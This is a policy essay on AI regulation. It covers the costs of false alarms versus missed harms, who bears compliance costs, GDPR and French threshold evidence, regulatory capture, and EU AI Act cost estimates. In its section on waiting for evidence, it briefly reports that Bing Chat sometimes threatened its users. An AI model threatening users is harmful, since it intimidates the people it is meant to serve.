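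Scientists have used AI to produce new viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants governments to build layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become "demonstrably effective". A successful attack would prove the weapons' effectiveness, but it would also be the harm that the defences were supposed to prevent.

People can argue that waiting for proof is too risky whatever the danger, even if it is imaginary. Officials in 1976 acted before a feared swine flu epidemic had begun, and it never came. One safeguard is to ask what evidence should appear before a disaster if the danger is real. Scientists who warned about the ozone layer predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led others to check. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, similarly ends with nine falsifiable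 predictions about how such an attack would happen. Regulators can test such predictions and act on the results without waiting for an attack, or drop the concern if the predictions keep failing.

### Benefits that never arrive

A Cato Institute paper on American state laws argues that AI will improve many industries and make new ones possible, as electricity and computers did. It cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years, and argues that the largest cost of regulation is the projects it prevents.

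The losses from a rule compound if it delays an increase in the growth rate rather than a one-time gain. If AI raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, a five-year delay would leave the economy about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would never close. If AI instead brought a one-time gain of 5%, the same delay would cost 5% of output for five years and nothing afterwards. Advocates of permission often have the first case in mind, but a country that adopts a technology late can catch up.

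The forecasts are for AI as a whole, but most rules would affect only part of it. If AI raised world output by 5% and a rule delayed a fiftieth of that gain for one year, the loss would be 0.1% of a year's output. That is still about $100 billion, too much for advocates of precaution to dismiss as an inconvenience.

Missed harms can also have lasting effects on growth. Herbosch (2026) warns in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that one reckless developer can undermine public trust even if most others behave responsibly. If people then refuse to use good products, or legislators pass harsher laws than they otherwise would have, the missed harm leads to a series of false alarms.

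### Bad rules and self-correcting markets

The most influential argument that false alarms cost more comes from competition law. Easterbrook (1984) argued in *Limits of Antitrust* that if a court wrongly allows a monopoly, high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down. If it wrongly forbids a useful business practice, the precedent also stops every other firm from using it, and competition cannot repair the damage. Manne quotes Easterbrook's conclusion that "the economic system corrects monopoly more readily than it corrects judicial errors". Manne adds that such errors are more likely and more costly in innovative markets, because courts understand new practices poorly and firms that see one innovation condemned may not attempt the next.

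Some evidence suggests that regulations persist. Adam Thierer's Technology Liberation Front essay cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. The survey does not show how many needed changing, since some old rules still work well. Governments can also reverse themselves quickly. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Repealing a statute usually takes longer.

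Economists dispute the other half of Easterbrook's premise. Baker (2015) argued in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* that monopolies often last and that new competitors can't be relied on to end them.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of correction. If an error costs the same amount each year until somebody corrects it, its total cost is roughly:

yearly cost / (discount rate + yearly chance of correction)

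Suppose a false alarm leads to a bad rule that costs 1 a year, a missed harm costs 3 a year, and the discount rate is 5%. If there is a 5% chance each year that legislators will repeal the rule, the false alarm's expected total cost is 1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10. If there is a 25% chance each year that the market will correct the missed harm, its expected total cost is 3/(0.05 + 0.25) = 10. The totals are equal, even though the missed harm costs three times as much each year, because it is likely to end sooner.

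If the harm is irreversible, the chance of correction is zero and the missed harm costs 3/0.05 = 60. That is six times the cost of the false alarm, whereas before the two were equal, so the probability of harm needed to justify restriction falls from 50% to about 14%. Making the rule easier to repeal lowers this threshold further. With a 50% yearly chance of repeal, the false alarm would cost only about 1.8, and the threshold would be about 3%.

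Easterbrook's premise therefore fails when the harm is irreversible, because competitors who can undercut a monopolist cannot undo an epidemic. It also fails for some reversible harms. Markets correct a bad product when its customers notice the damage and can go elsewhere, but this does not help if the damage falls on other people. The premise remains plausible for much of what AI does, such as writing advertisements or giving software advice, because dissatisfied customers can stop paying.

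### Precautions with victims of their own

Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. If a government restricts nuclear power because of the risk of an accident, utilities may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who must prevent every possible harm can therefore neither allow nuclear power nor restrict it. People think the principle gives clear advice because they notice the new danger and overlook the ones they are used to.

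Driverless cars raise the same problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticize resistance to these cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If they are right, a ban would prevent crashes caused by software but allow a larger number caused by human drivers. Someone who counts only the software's crashes would miss those additional ones.

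Precautions carry risks, as Sunstein argues, but the risks on each side may not be equal, so a regulator still has to compare them. His criticism also does not apply to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider what the precautions would cost and what dangers they might create.

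### Thierer's case for permission by default

Thierer's main argument is that developers discover many faults only after people start using a product, and use what they learn to improve it. A rule that forbids use until the developer has found every fault prevents the experience that would reveal them. Thierer would rather let developers experiment, and to address harm afterwards, rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

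These remedies work best for harms that are small enough to recover from. Thierer recognizes this and would permit the most extreme precautions when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or directly threatening to life and limb. Because the list ends in "or", an irreversible harm seems to qualify even if it is not immediate. Thierer also wants critics to support their fears with a proper risk-benefit analysis, and considers most AI products too ordinary to need such treatment.

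Thierer and many advocates of precaution therefore disagree much less than their slogans suggest. Both would allow a shopping assistant and restrict an autonomous weapon. They would disagree about a frontier model, because the same model might help one person with homework and another with a pathogen. An exception for dangerous applications does not settle whether developers may release a model with both dangerous and ordinary uses. If critics have to prove the danger first, Thierer's default also has the problem that proof can come too late.

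### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Newsom and several members of Congress objected that the bill targeted dangers nobody had observed. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) took a more moderate position. It argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. It also called for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology.

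Casper and colleagues reply that waiting will not by itself produce the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A government that relies on companies to volunteer such information may therefore go without it for a long time.

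Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They argue that if the government required developers to register large models, the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI.

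The cost of the paperwork should be compared with the harm that registration would prevent, not with all the risks of AI, because registration would not remove all of them. If 50 developers each spent $100,000 on it, the total would be $5 million. To be worth that, registration would have to reduce the probability of a $100 billion disaster by at least one in 20,000. That seems a modest requirement, so registration may well be worth the cost, but only if somebody reads the registrations and can act on them.

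Some of the other 14 measures that Casper and colleagues propose could cost much more. They include independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, and allowing courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. If courts treated the most cautious company's practices as the standard, a duty to keep documents would start to limit what developers could release. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised the most burdensome measures, which is less reassuring for a small developer that hasn't. They also accept that new information could lead to stricter rules, but argue that legislators would then be responding to evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy want.

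Each side has questioned the other's motives or rigour. Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, and compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they don't refute it. Tobacco companies were disputing evidence of harm that had already occurred, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is mostly indirect.

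The two sides disagree less about policy than their arguments suggest. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues criticize them for giving regulators no particular role. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, reports that people who expect AI to transform the world within years and people who expect slower change both support developer transparency and independent audits.

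Some critics think even this approach is too slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to begin with transparency laws and use the resulting evidence to design stricter ones, partly because prescriptive laws can turn into "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that Amodei also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second round of legislation. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since a law requiring practices it already follows would cost it less than stricter rules. The objection is serious if Amodei's forecast is right, but gathering evidence first looks much better if powerful AI arrives a decade later than he expects.

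### Is there a trade-off at all?

Herbosch argues that governments need not choose between safety and innovation, because clear rules can reassure investors and customers, and a lack of rules leaves courts to apply old laws to AI inconsistently. Herbosch compares the EU's AI Act with a proposed ten-year ban on American state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Herbosch thinks both would fail by their own standards, because the AI Act imposes unnecessary restrictions without solving the practical problems of existing law, while the ban would have prevented states from addressing those problems.

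Herbosch recommends a few inexpensive procedural duties, such as keeping records of how a model performs and sharing information about risks. Like a more powerful test, better records can reduce both false alarms and missed harms, so the regulator does not have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

But the regulator must still decide what to do with a model that is still under suspicion after the test. Herbosch acknowledges that substantive restrictions can seriously limit innovation, so the regulator faces the same trade-off whenever record-keeping isn't enough. Herbosch also bases the analysis on liability and discrimination law, where courts can usually compensate victims. The recommendation extends to much more advanced AI, but Herbosch offers less evidence that documentation would be enough to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

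### Making missed harms less costly

Governments can reduce the cost of a missed harm by preparing hospitals for outbreaks or making computer networks easier to restore after an attack, though most of this debate treats that cost as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on training models to behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

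Their position grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. In the newer essay, they and Bommasani agree that AI will be transformative but expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They criticize some of the industry's strongest opponents for focusing on slowing AI development, although they accept that slower change can provide useful time.

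Resilience, like a sandbox, affects when to restrict by reducing the damage from a missed harm. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, preparations that prevented 90% of the damage would raise the threshold for restriction from about a 1% chance of harm to about 9%. They would also help against foreign models and other threats that the regulator could not stop.

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) suggest that such a programme for biological threats could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source, and strengthening supply chains. They also include the governance of AI models, so they treat resilience as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement.

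Efforts to build resilience can also respond to false alarms, as the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign did. A general system for detecting outbreaks is a safer investment than a vaccine for one predicted disease, since it remains useful if the prediction is wrong. But preparations take time, taxpayers usually have to fund them, and they can't reverse extinction. A regulator who expects resilience to make a release safe should check that the preparations exist.

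### When both errors could be catastrophic

The case for precaution looks overwhelming if a missed harm could kill millions and a false alarm only delays a product. It is much weaker if the delayed product could have prevented a disaster of the same size. Let p_A be the probability of a catastrophe if the regulator allows the technology and p_R the probability if the regulator restricts it. If L is the loss from the catastrophe and B is the ordinary benefit lost through restriction, restriction is the better choice when:

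(p_A − p_R) × L > B

If p_A and p_R are both 2%, restriction does not reduce the expected loss from catastrophe, however large L is, and its only effect is to lose the benefit. If p_A is 2% and p_R is 1.5%, the case for restriction depends on a difference of half a percentage point. Small errors in either estimate could reverse the decision, and a larger L would only increase the harm from a wrong decision.

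So it is important to specify what the restriction would do. A permanent ban gives up any chance of AI preventing disasters, while a six-month delay gives up that chance only for six months. A rule that forbade AI from helping to make pathogens but allowed vaccine research would reduce p_A without raising p_R by much. But a restriction that slowed only cautious developers could raise p_R, because less cautious ones might then reach the same capability first.

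Jones also finds that the acceptable risk of extinction is much higher if AI helps people live longer, because the benefit is then no longer just extra consumption that rich people hardly need. For example, someone with 40 years left might be offered a technology that would either double that or kill everyone immediately. If they cared only about their own expected years of life, and valued later years as much as earlier ones, they would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept far less, because extinction would prevent those people from ever living, whereas a delay would still let them have the longer lives.

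## How the cost of a false alarm spreads across firms and customers

The formulas for when to intervene use a single number for the cost of a false alarm, but several groups share that cost, and the firm that a law names may pay little of it. A company that has to run unnecessary tests can pass the cost to its owners through lower profits or to its customers through higher prices. It can also drop the product, leave the market, or never enter it. Nobody may then spend anything on compliance, but the losses can exceed what compliance would have cost.

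### Who pays for a mistaken rule

Suppose an imaginary transcription service is harmless and lasts one year. Each extra dollar on the price loses it 1,000 subscribers, and at $100 it would have none. Serving each subscriber costs $20. The most profitable price is $60, which brings 40,000 subscribers and a profit of $1.6 million. Nearly all of the subscribers would have paid more than $60, and together they would have paid $800,000 more than they do.

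| Mistaken rule | What the developer does | Developer's loss | Customers' loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $10 for each subscriber | Raises the price to $65 | $375,000 | $187,500 | $562,500 |
| Costs $350,000 in total | Absorbs the cost | $350,000 | $0 | $350,000 |
| Costs $2 million in total | Withdraws the service | $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Costs $500,000 in total, and the developer has yet to spend $1.2 million on development | Never builds the service | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |

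In the first row, the developer passes on half of the $10 compliance cost per customer, and 5,000 people cancel. Compliance for the remaining 35,000 costs $350,000, but the developer and customers together lose $562,500 because they also lose the value both got from the cancelled subscriptions.

A fixed compliance cost of $350,000, by contrast, falls entirely on the developer. The most profitable price is still $60, because the cost doesn't depend on the number of subscribers. Customers lose nothing unless the cost is high enough to make the developer withdraw the service. At $2 million, the developer does withdraw it, so nobody pays the compliance cost, but customers lose the service.

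The last row shows why a rule can block new products while leaving old ones in place. An existing service would survive a $500,000 duty, since it would still earn $1.1 million and its development money is already spent. A developer who has not yet spent that money would expect to lose $100,000, so wouldn't start. A survey of compliance spending would miss the lost product, because its developer would never have paid to comply.

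These figures assume that customers have nowhere else to go. If a similar service is available, they lose less, and part of the developer's loss is a rival's gain. In a competitive market where every seller faces the same extra cost per unit, the customers' share of it is roughly:

responsiveness of supply / (responsiveness of supply + responsiveness of demand)

If a 1% rise in price increases supply by 3% and reduces demand by 1%, customers pay three-quarters of the cost. A seller that faces the cost alone can pass on very little, because its customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't. If a developer spends $1 million on compliance and recovers $750,000 through higher prices, adding the two figures to get a loss of $1.75 million counts the $750,000 twice.

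### The same duty on a small firm and a large one

A duty that costs each firm $2 million a year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate for any AI law) takes 20% of revenue from a firm with sales of $10 million and 0.02% from a firm with sales of $10 billion. If both normally keep 10% of revenue as profit, the small firm's $1 million profit becomes a $1 million loss, while the large firm's profit falls from $1 billion to $998 million. The small firm would have to raise its prices by 20% to recover the cost, and its customers could then switch to the large firm, which would need to raise its prices by only 0.02%.

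Revenue can be a poor measure of what an AI start-up can afford. A firm with almost no sales but $500 million from investors can pay $2 million quite easily. The duty is a much bigger problem for a firm with neither sales nor investment.

Legislators often deal with this by exempting small firms. Suppose the duty applies only to firms with revenue of at least $50 million, and every firm still has a profit margin of 10%.

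| Revenue | Duty as a share of revenue | Profit after the duty |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | $1 million |
| $49 million | 0% | $4.9 million |
| $50 million | 4% | $3 million |
| $60 million | 3.3% | $4 million |
| $70 million | 2.9% | $5 million |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | $998 million |

The exemption protects the smallest firm but creates a jump in costs at $50 million in revenue. A firm that grows from $49 million to $50 million loses $1.9 million of profit, and it must reach almost $70 million before it is as well off as it was at $49 million. This gap equals the cost of the duty divided by the profit margin. Raising the exemption to $500 million would leave the gap just as wide, but it would matter less because a firm would need to grow by only 4% to cross it, instead of 40%.

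A firm near the threshold has reasons to stop growing, split in two, or sell itself to a large company that already has a compliance department. Phasing the duty in gradually would avoid this. If its cost rose evenly from zero at $50 million in sales to $2 million at $150 million, each extra $10 million of sales would bring $1 million of profit and add only $200,000 to the cost of the duty. Some duties are hard to phase in, since half a safety report may be of little use, but a law can require a simpler report from medium-sized firms.

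### Evidence from firms near a size limit

French labour law has such a threshold at 50 employees. A firm that reaches it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of innovative firms falls sharply just below the threshold. This could have other causes, so the paper also examined what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets for reasons outside its control. Firms generally innovated more in response, but those just under the threshold responded much less.

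From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms that innovate less once they reach a certain size. Only incremental innovation fell, because a firm that was going to cross the size threshold anyway had a reason to aim for a large advance rather than end up just above it. The estimate excludes any benefit to employees.

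Exemptions can also leave medium-sized firms with the heaviest burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. It was highest in firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

In a Cato Institute brief with Michael Simkovic, they explain that they got these figures by matching descriptions of what people do in each occupation with American wage data for about 1.2 million establishments between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined it. They say mid-sized firms spend a larger share because small firms are exempt from many duties and large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. Differences in enforcement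 did not explain the pattern.

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) uses the cost estimates that American agencies publish with their environmental, workplace and similar rules. It finds an average cost of $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large firms in the same state and industry.

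The studies measure different things, so a small factory that has to buy an expensive filter shows up clearly in Singla's data but hardly at all in a count of wages. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic did not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system, which is the cost an entrant would notice most. Their result is good evidence that exemptions can protect small existing firms, but it doesn't show that starting a firm is cheap.

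### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires firms to limit their use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Economists have studied it heavily, and AI policy writers on every side cite the results.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The store lost about a third of its apps, but those apps were little used, with a combined market share of about 3%.

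The fall in new apps may have mattered more. Entry dropped by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. It seems that developers often couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, because otherwise the higher cost would have stopped mainly the failures. Janßen and colleagues use a model of how users choose between apps to estimate that the benefit to users would eventually fall by 32%. The estimate leaves out any value people place on the extra privacy, except where that privacy affected which apps they used.

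In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These apps correspond to the withdrawn and unlaunched products in the transcription example. The survey probably understates the effect because it covered only developers who were still in business.

Some of the lost apps may have been correctly restricted, since the law was meant to discourage apps that ask for access to sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts. Of those apps, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that asked for no such access. The exits in the second group look more like false alarms, although a harmless permission list doesn't prove that an app handled data properly.

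Janßen and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR affected developers almost everywhere. Among apps made in the EU, 42.1% left in the following year, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside it. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that the lack of a control group makes the exit figures unreliable and that the study also omits a key variable. Google had announced minimum technical standards for apps in December 2017 and began removing outdated ones in 2018. Apple had been removing old apps from its store all along, and the number of apps there did not fall by close to a third.

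This objection is strong against the exit figure but weaker against the entry figure, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. Still, entry had started to fall in 2017, and by 2020 it was down to about 60,000 apps a quarter in the Play Store, from about 100,000 just after the law took effect. Developers may have anticipated the law, but a maturing market would show much the same decline. The GDPR probably deterred some good apps, but the evidence is too weak to say with confidence that it deterred half of them.

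### Suppliers and investors after the GDPR

A rule can also hurt small firms through their customers' choices. Websites rely on outside suppliers for advertising, video hosting and visitor counts, and under the GDPR a website could be held responsible for what a supplier did with its visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the suppliers of more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

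A small supplier could therefore lose business even if its own compliance cost nothing. Johnson and colleagues suggest that website owners may have considered large suppliers legally safer, or just better.

The effect did not last in most of the market. By the end of 2018, total use of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their levels before the law. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw no enforcement. The industry was also growing quickly, which would have hidden a lasting loss.

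Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019 and found that the GDPR reduced the monthly number of EU deals by 26.1% relative to American ones. Deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% for domestic investors, perhaps because foreigners found the new legal risk harder to judge. The reduction was larger for young firms, at 30.3% for those up to three years old, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher.

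EU deals can fall relative to American ones simply because American deals rise. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, the number of deals was roughly flat in the EU between 2017 and 2018 but rose by 50% in the United States and elsewhere. That alone would be a relative fall of a third, and something other than European law could have caused the American rise.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) later addressed part of this problem in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* They compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, which removes the effect of any boom that lifted all American industries equally. They still found a relative decline of 19.2% in European deals that involved American investors but no European ones. An American boom limited to data-heavy industries could still explain some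 of that decline.

These numbers all describe the firms and markets that the law hit hardest, and the average effect was much smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites estimates that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and raised production costs by between 0.1% and 0.6%. It describes the uneven distribution as the more robust finding, with small firms bearing the cost and large ones benefiting from the concentration. A modest average is consistent with serious harm to a few firms. For example, a $2 million duty is a heavy burden for a $10 million firm, but it hardly shows in the combined accounts of that firm and a $10 billion one.

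### Which of these findings apply to AI

The fixed-cost problem should carry over to any AI rule that requires the same paperwork from every firm, and the preference for large suppliers should carry over too. A hospital that could be sued over an AI system has a reason to buy from a company whose lawyers and safety reports it has heard of, even if a smaller company's system is just as safe. Investors may also hold off until they can tell how a regulator will enforce an AI law, and start-ups need investors more than other firms do.

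The size of the GDPR effects is much less likely to carry over. The GDPR applied even to hobbyists with a single app, whereas laws about frontier models apply to developers that spend enormous sums on computing. If a company spends $1 billion to train a model, a duty that costs $2 million to meet adds 0.2% to that expense. The GDPR's effects also went beyond paperwork, as 38% of surveyed app developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A duty to publish a safety report leaves a developer free to sell its product, so the cost should be closer to that of the paperwork alone. A ban on release would also take away the product's revenue.

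The French evidence should apply to any AI law with a sharp threshold, but the number of employees would be a strange choice of threshold, because a few dozen people with access to enough computers can train a powerful model, while a company with 10,000 employees may only use a chatbot to answer its mail.

How the cost spreads also depends on which firm in the supply chain is regulated. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which one provider sells a language model to firms that adapt it for their own customers. It finds that those firms may refuse to use the model at all if the rules for them are too strict. Audits of the provider that are too strict may drive it out of the market, leaving every firm that depended on the model without its supplier. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how strict is too strict.

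The history of nuclear power suggests a longer-lasting harm. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) recount in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that American researchers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. The industry settled on light water reactors, though few people even then considered them the most promising for safety or efficiency.

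An AI rule could do something similar if it specified tests that only today's kind of model can pass. This would hurt the people who would have built or used the alternatives. But the AI industry would have more chances to correct a bad choice, because developers train new models every few months, while reactors take years to build and decades to replace. A rule that specifies the result and lets the developer choose the method would reduce the risk further.

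### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest firms, turns regulation to its own advantage. People who cite it against AI rules usually argue that incumbents ask for rules that raise their rivals' costs more than their own, so the rules serve the incumbents. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of such a strategy in 2025. ICLE, a law and economics research centre that wants governments to hold off on AI-specific rules, argues that compliance costs act as a barrier to entry for smaller firms. People who want more regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects the view that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

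**Some incumbents ask for regulation.** In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that gave a federal agency power over tobacco, and its smaller competitors opposed it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". To test whether this was typical, Macedoni and Weinberger used a machine-learning program to classify more than 20,000 lobbying reports. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than a firm at the 25th. The pattern was strongest in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Firms with large investments in physical equipment tended to oppose regulation, while firms whose main asset was intellectual property could adapt more easily. The largest AI developers have valuable software and, in many cases, huge investments in data centres, so it isn't obvious from this finding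 whether they would support or oppose regulation.

Large firms also oppose many rules. Singla examined companies' comments on proposed American regulations and found that large firms oppose regulation on average but push for rules that hurt small firms. In AI, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. Whether incumbents want regulation therefore depends on the incumbent and the rule.

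Law and McLaughlin, in *Industry Size and Regulation*, found no statistically significant link in American states between the number of restrictions on an industry and either its average firm size or the share of jobs in its largest firms. We would expect such a link if dominant firms could usually get the regulation they wanted. But counting restrictions doesn't show whom each one favours, so regulatory capture could still explain particular rules.

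A rule that imposes a fixed cost with no exemption plausibly raises smaller rivals' costs more than an incumbent's, relative to sales. An incumbent with a 10% profit margin that pays $2 million for compliance needs more than $20 million in extra sales from the rule to come out ahead. If the rule closed five rivals with sales of $10 million each, the incumbent would need to win 40% of their business to break even.

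An exemption for firms with sales below $50 million would reverse this. All five rivals would stay in business, and the incumbent would have spent $2 million without eliminating any of them. It might still benefit if the $50 million threshold discouraged a medium-sized rival from growing. The argument is also weak where the main rivals are other giants, because a duty costing $2 million would not drive a company like Google out of AI. A giant could gain an advantage over another if the law required something that it already does and its competitor doesn't.

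ICLE cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost American firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. These figures don't establish that small businesses bear a disproportionate burden, because about a fifth of the cost is disproportionate only if they have less than that share of sales.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the rules benefit incumbents. The public may benefit too. Philip Morris's reasons for supporting the 2009 tobacco law don't determine whether it improved anyone's health. If a rule prevents a disaster that would have cost $1 billion and also gives an incumbent $5 million at its rivals' expense, it is probably worth having, though legislators should look for a version without the $5 million transfer. A rule that prevents no harm is a bad rule even if incumbents hate it.

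A company's motives matter more when deciding whether to believe its claim that a rule would be cheap or ruinous to obey.

Legislators can learn something about a company's motives for supporting a bill by offering to exempt small firms. If the company then withdraws its support, it probably wanted the bill as a barrier to smaller competitors. Continued support is weaker evidence of good intentions, because the company may be backing a mild law to avoid a stricter one.

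## What complying with AI rules has been estimated to cost

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost concern the EU's AI Act, and several of them rely on a single 2021 study. The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes such as hiring, lending, policing or running a power grid, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so all estimates of their cost are forecasts.

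### The study behind the European figures

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of complying with five requirements proposed for the EU's AI Act in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission, which proposed the Act, paid for the study, and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried it out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The researchers started from an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the requirements would create, estimated how long each would take using standard tables from the German statistical office, and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

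| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The estimated total compliance cost is 17% of the development cost. It includes 343 hours of administrative work, a fifth of a full-time employee's salary, and €5,500 for data and security testing. Experts made these estimates before anyone had complied with the rules, and companies reviewed them in a workshop. At another workshop, most of the experts thought the assumed rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling both the hourly rate and the salary would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

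Some companies would also need an outside body to certify the system. Renda and colleagues estimate that this would cost €23,000 for a new certification, or €16,800 if the system is part of a product that already goes through a safety check. Most of the money would go to the certifier, at €300 to €400 an hour. Renda and colleagues warn that few certifiers are qualified to examine software, so early prices could be much higher.

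The largest item is a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Creating one from scratch and taking a first product through it would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, plus €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. These figures came mainly from interviews with one health software expert at Philips, who described a 100-person company launching a medical device. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback considered his figures the most realistic.

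Renda and colleagues adapted the figures for smaller companies by treating about half of the set-up cost, and all of the yearly cost, as fixed. By their formula, a company with 100 employees would pay €264,000 to €401,000 in the first year, and one with 10 employees would pay €177,000 to €252,000. The larger company would pay at most about €4,000 per employee, and the smaller one at least €17,700. They accept that the upfront expense could keep small firms out of the market, and suggest that these firms share testing facilities and legal advice.

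### The dispute over €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger estimate, that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also puts the cost to a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

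Mueller used the Commission's study, and its researchers objected to how he used it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) argues that he applied the 17% cost to all spending on AI, although most of the duties cover only high-risk systems. It also says he ignored work firms would do anyway, such as checking that their products are accurate.

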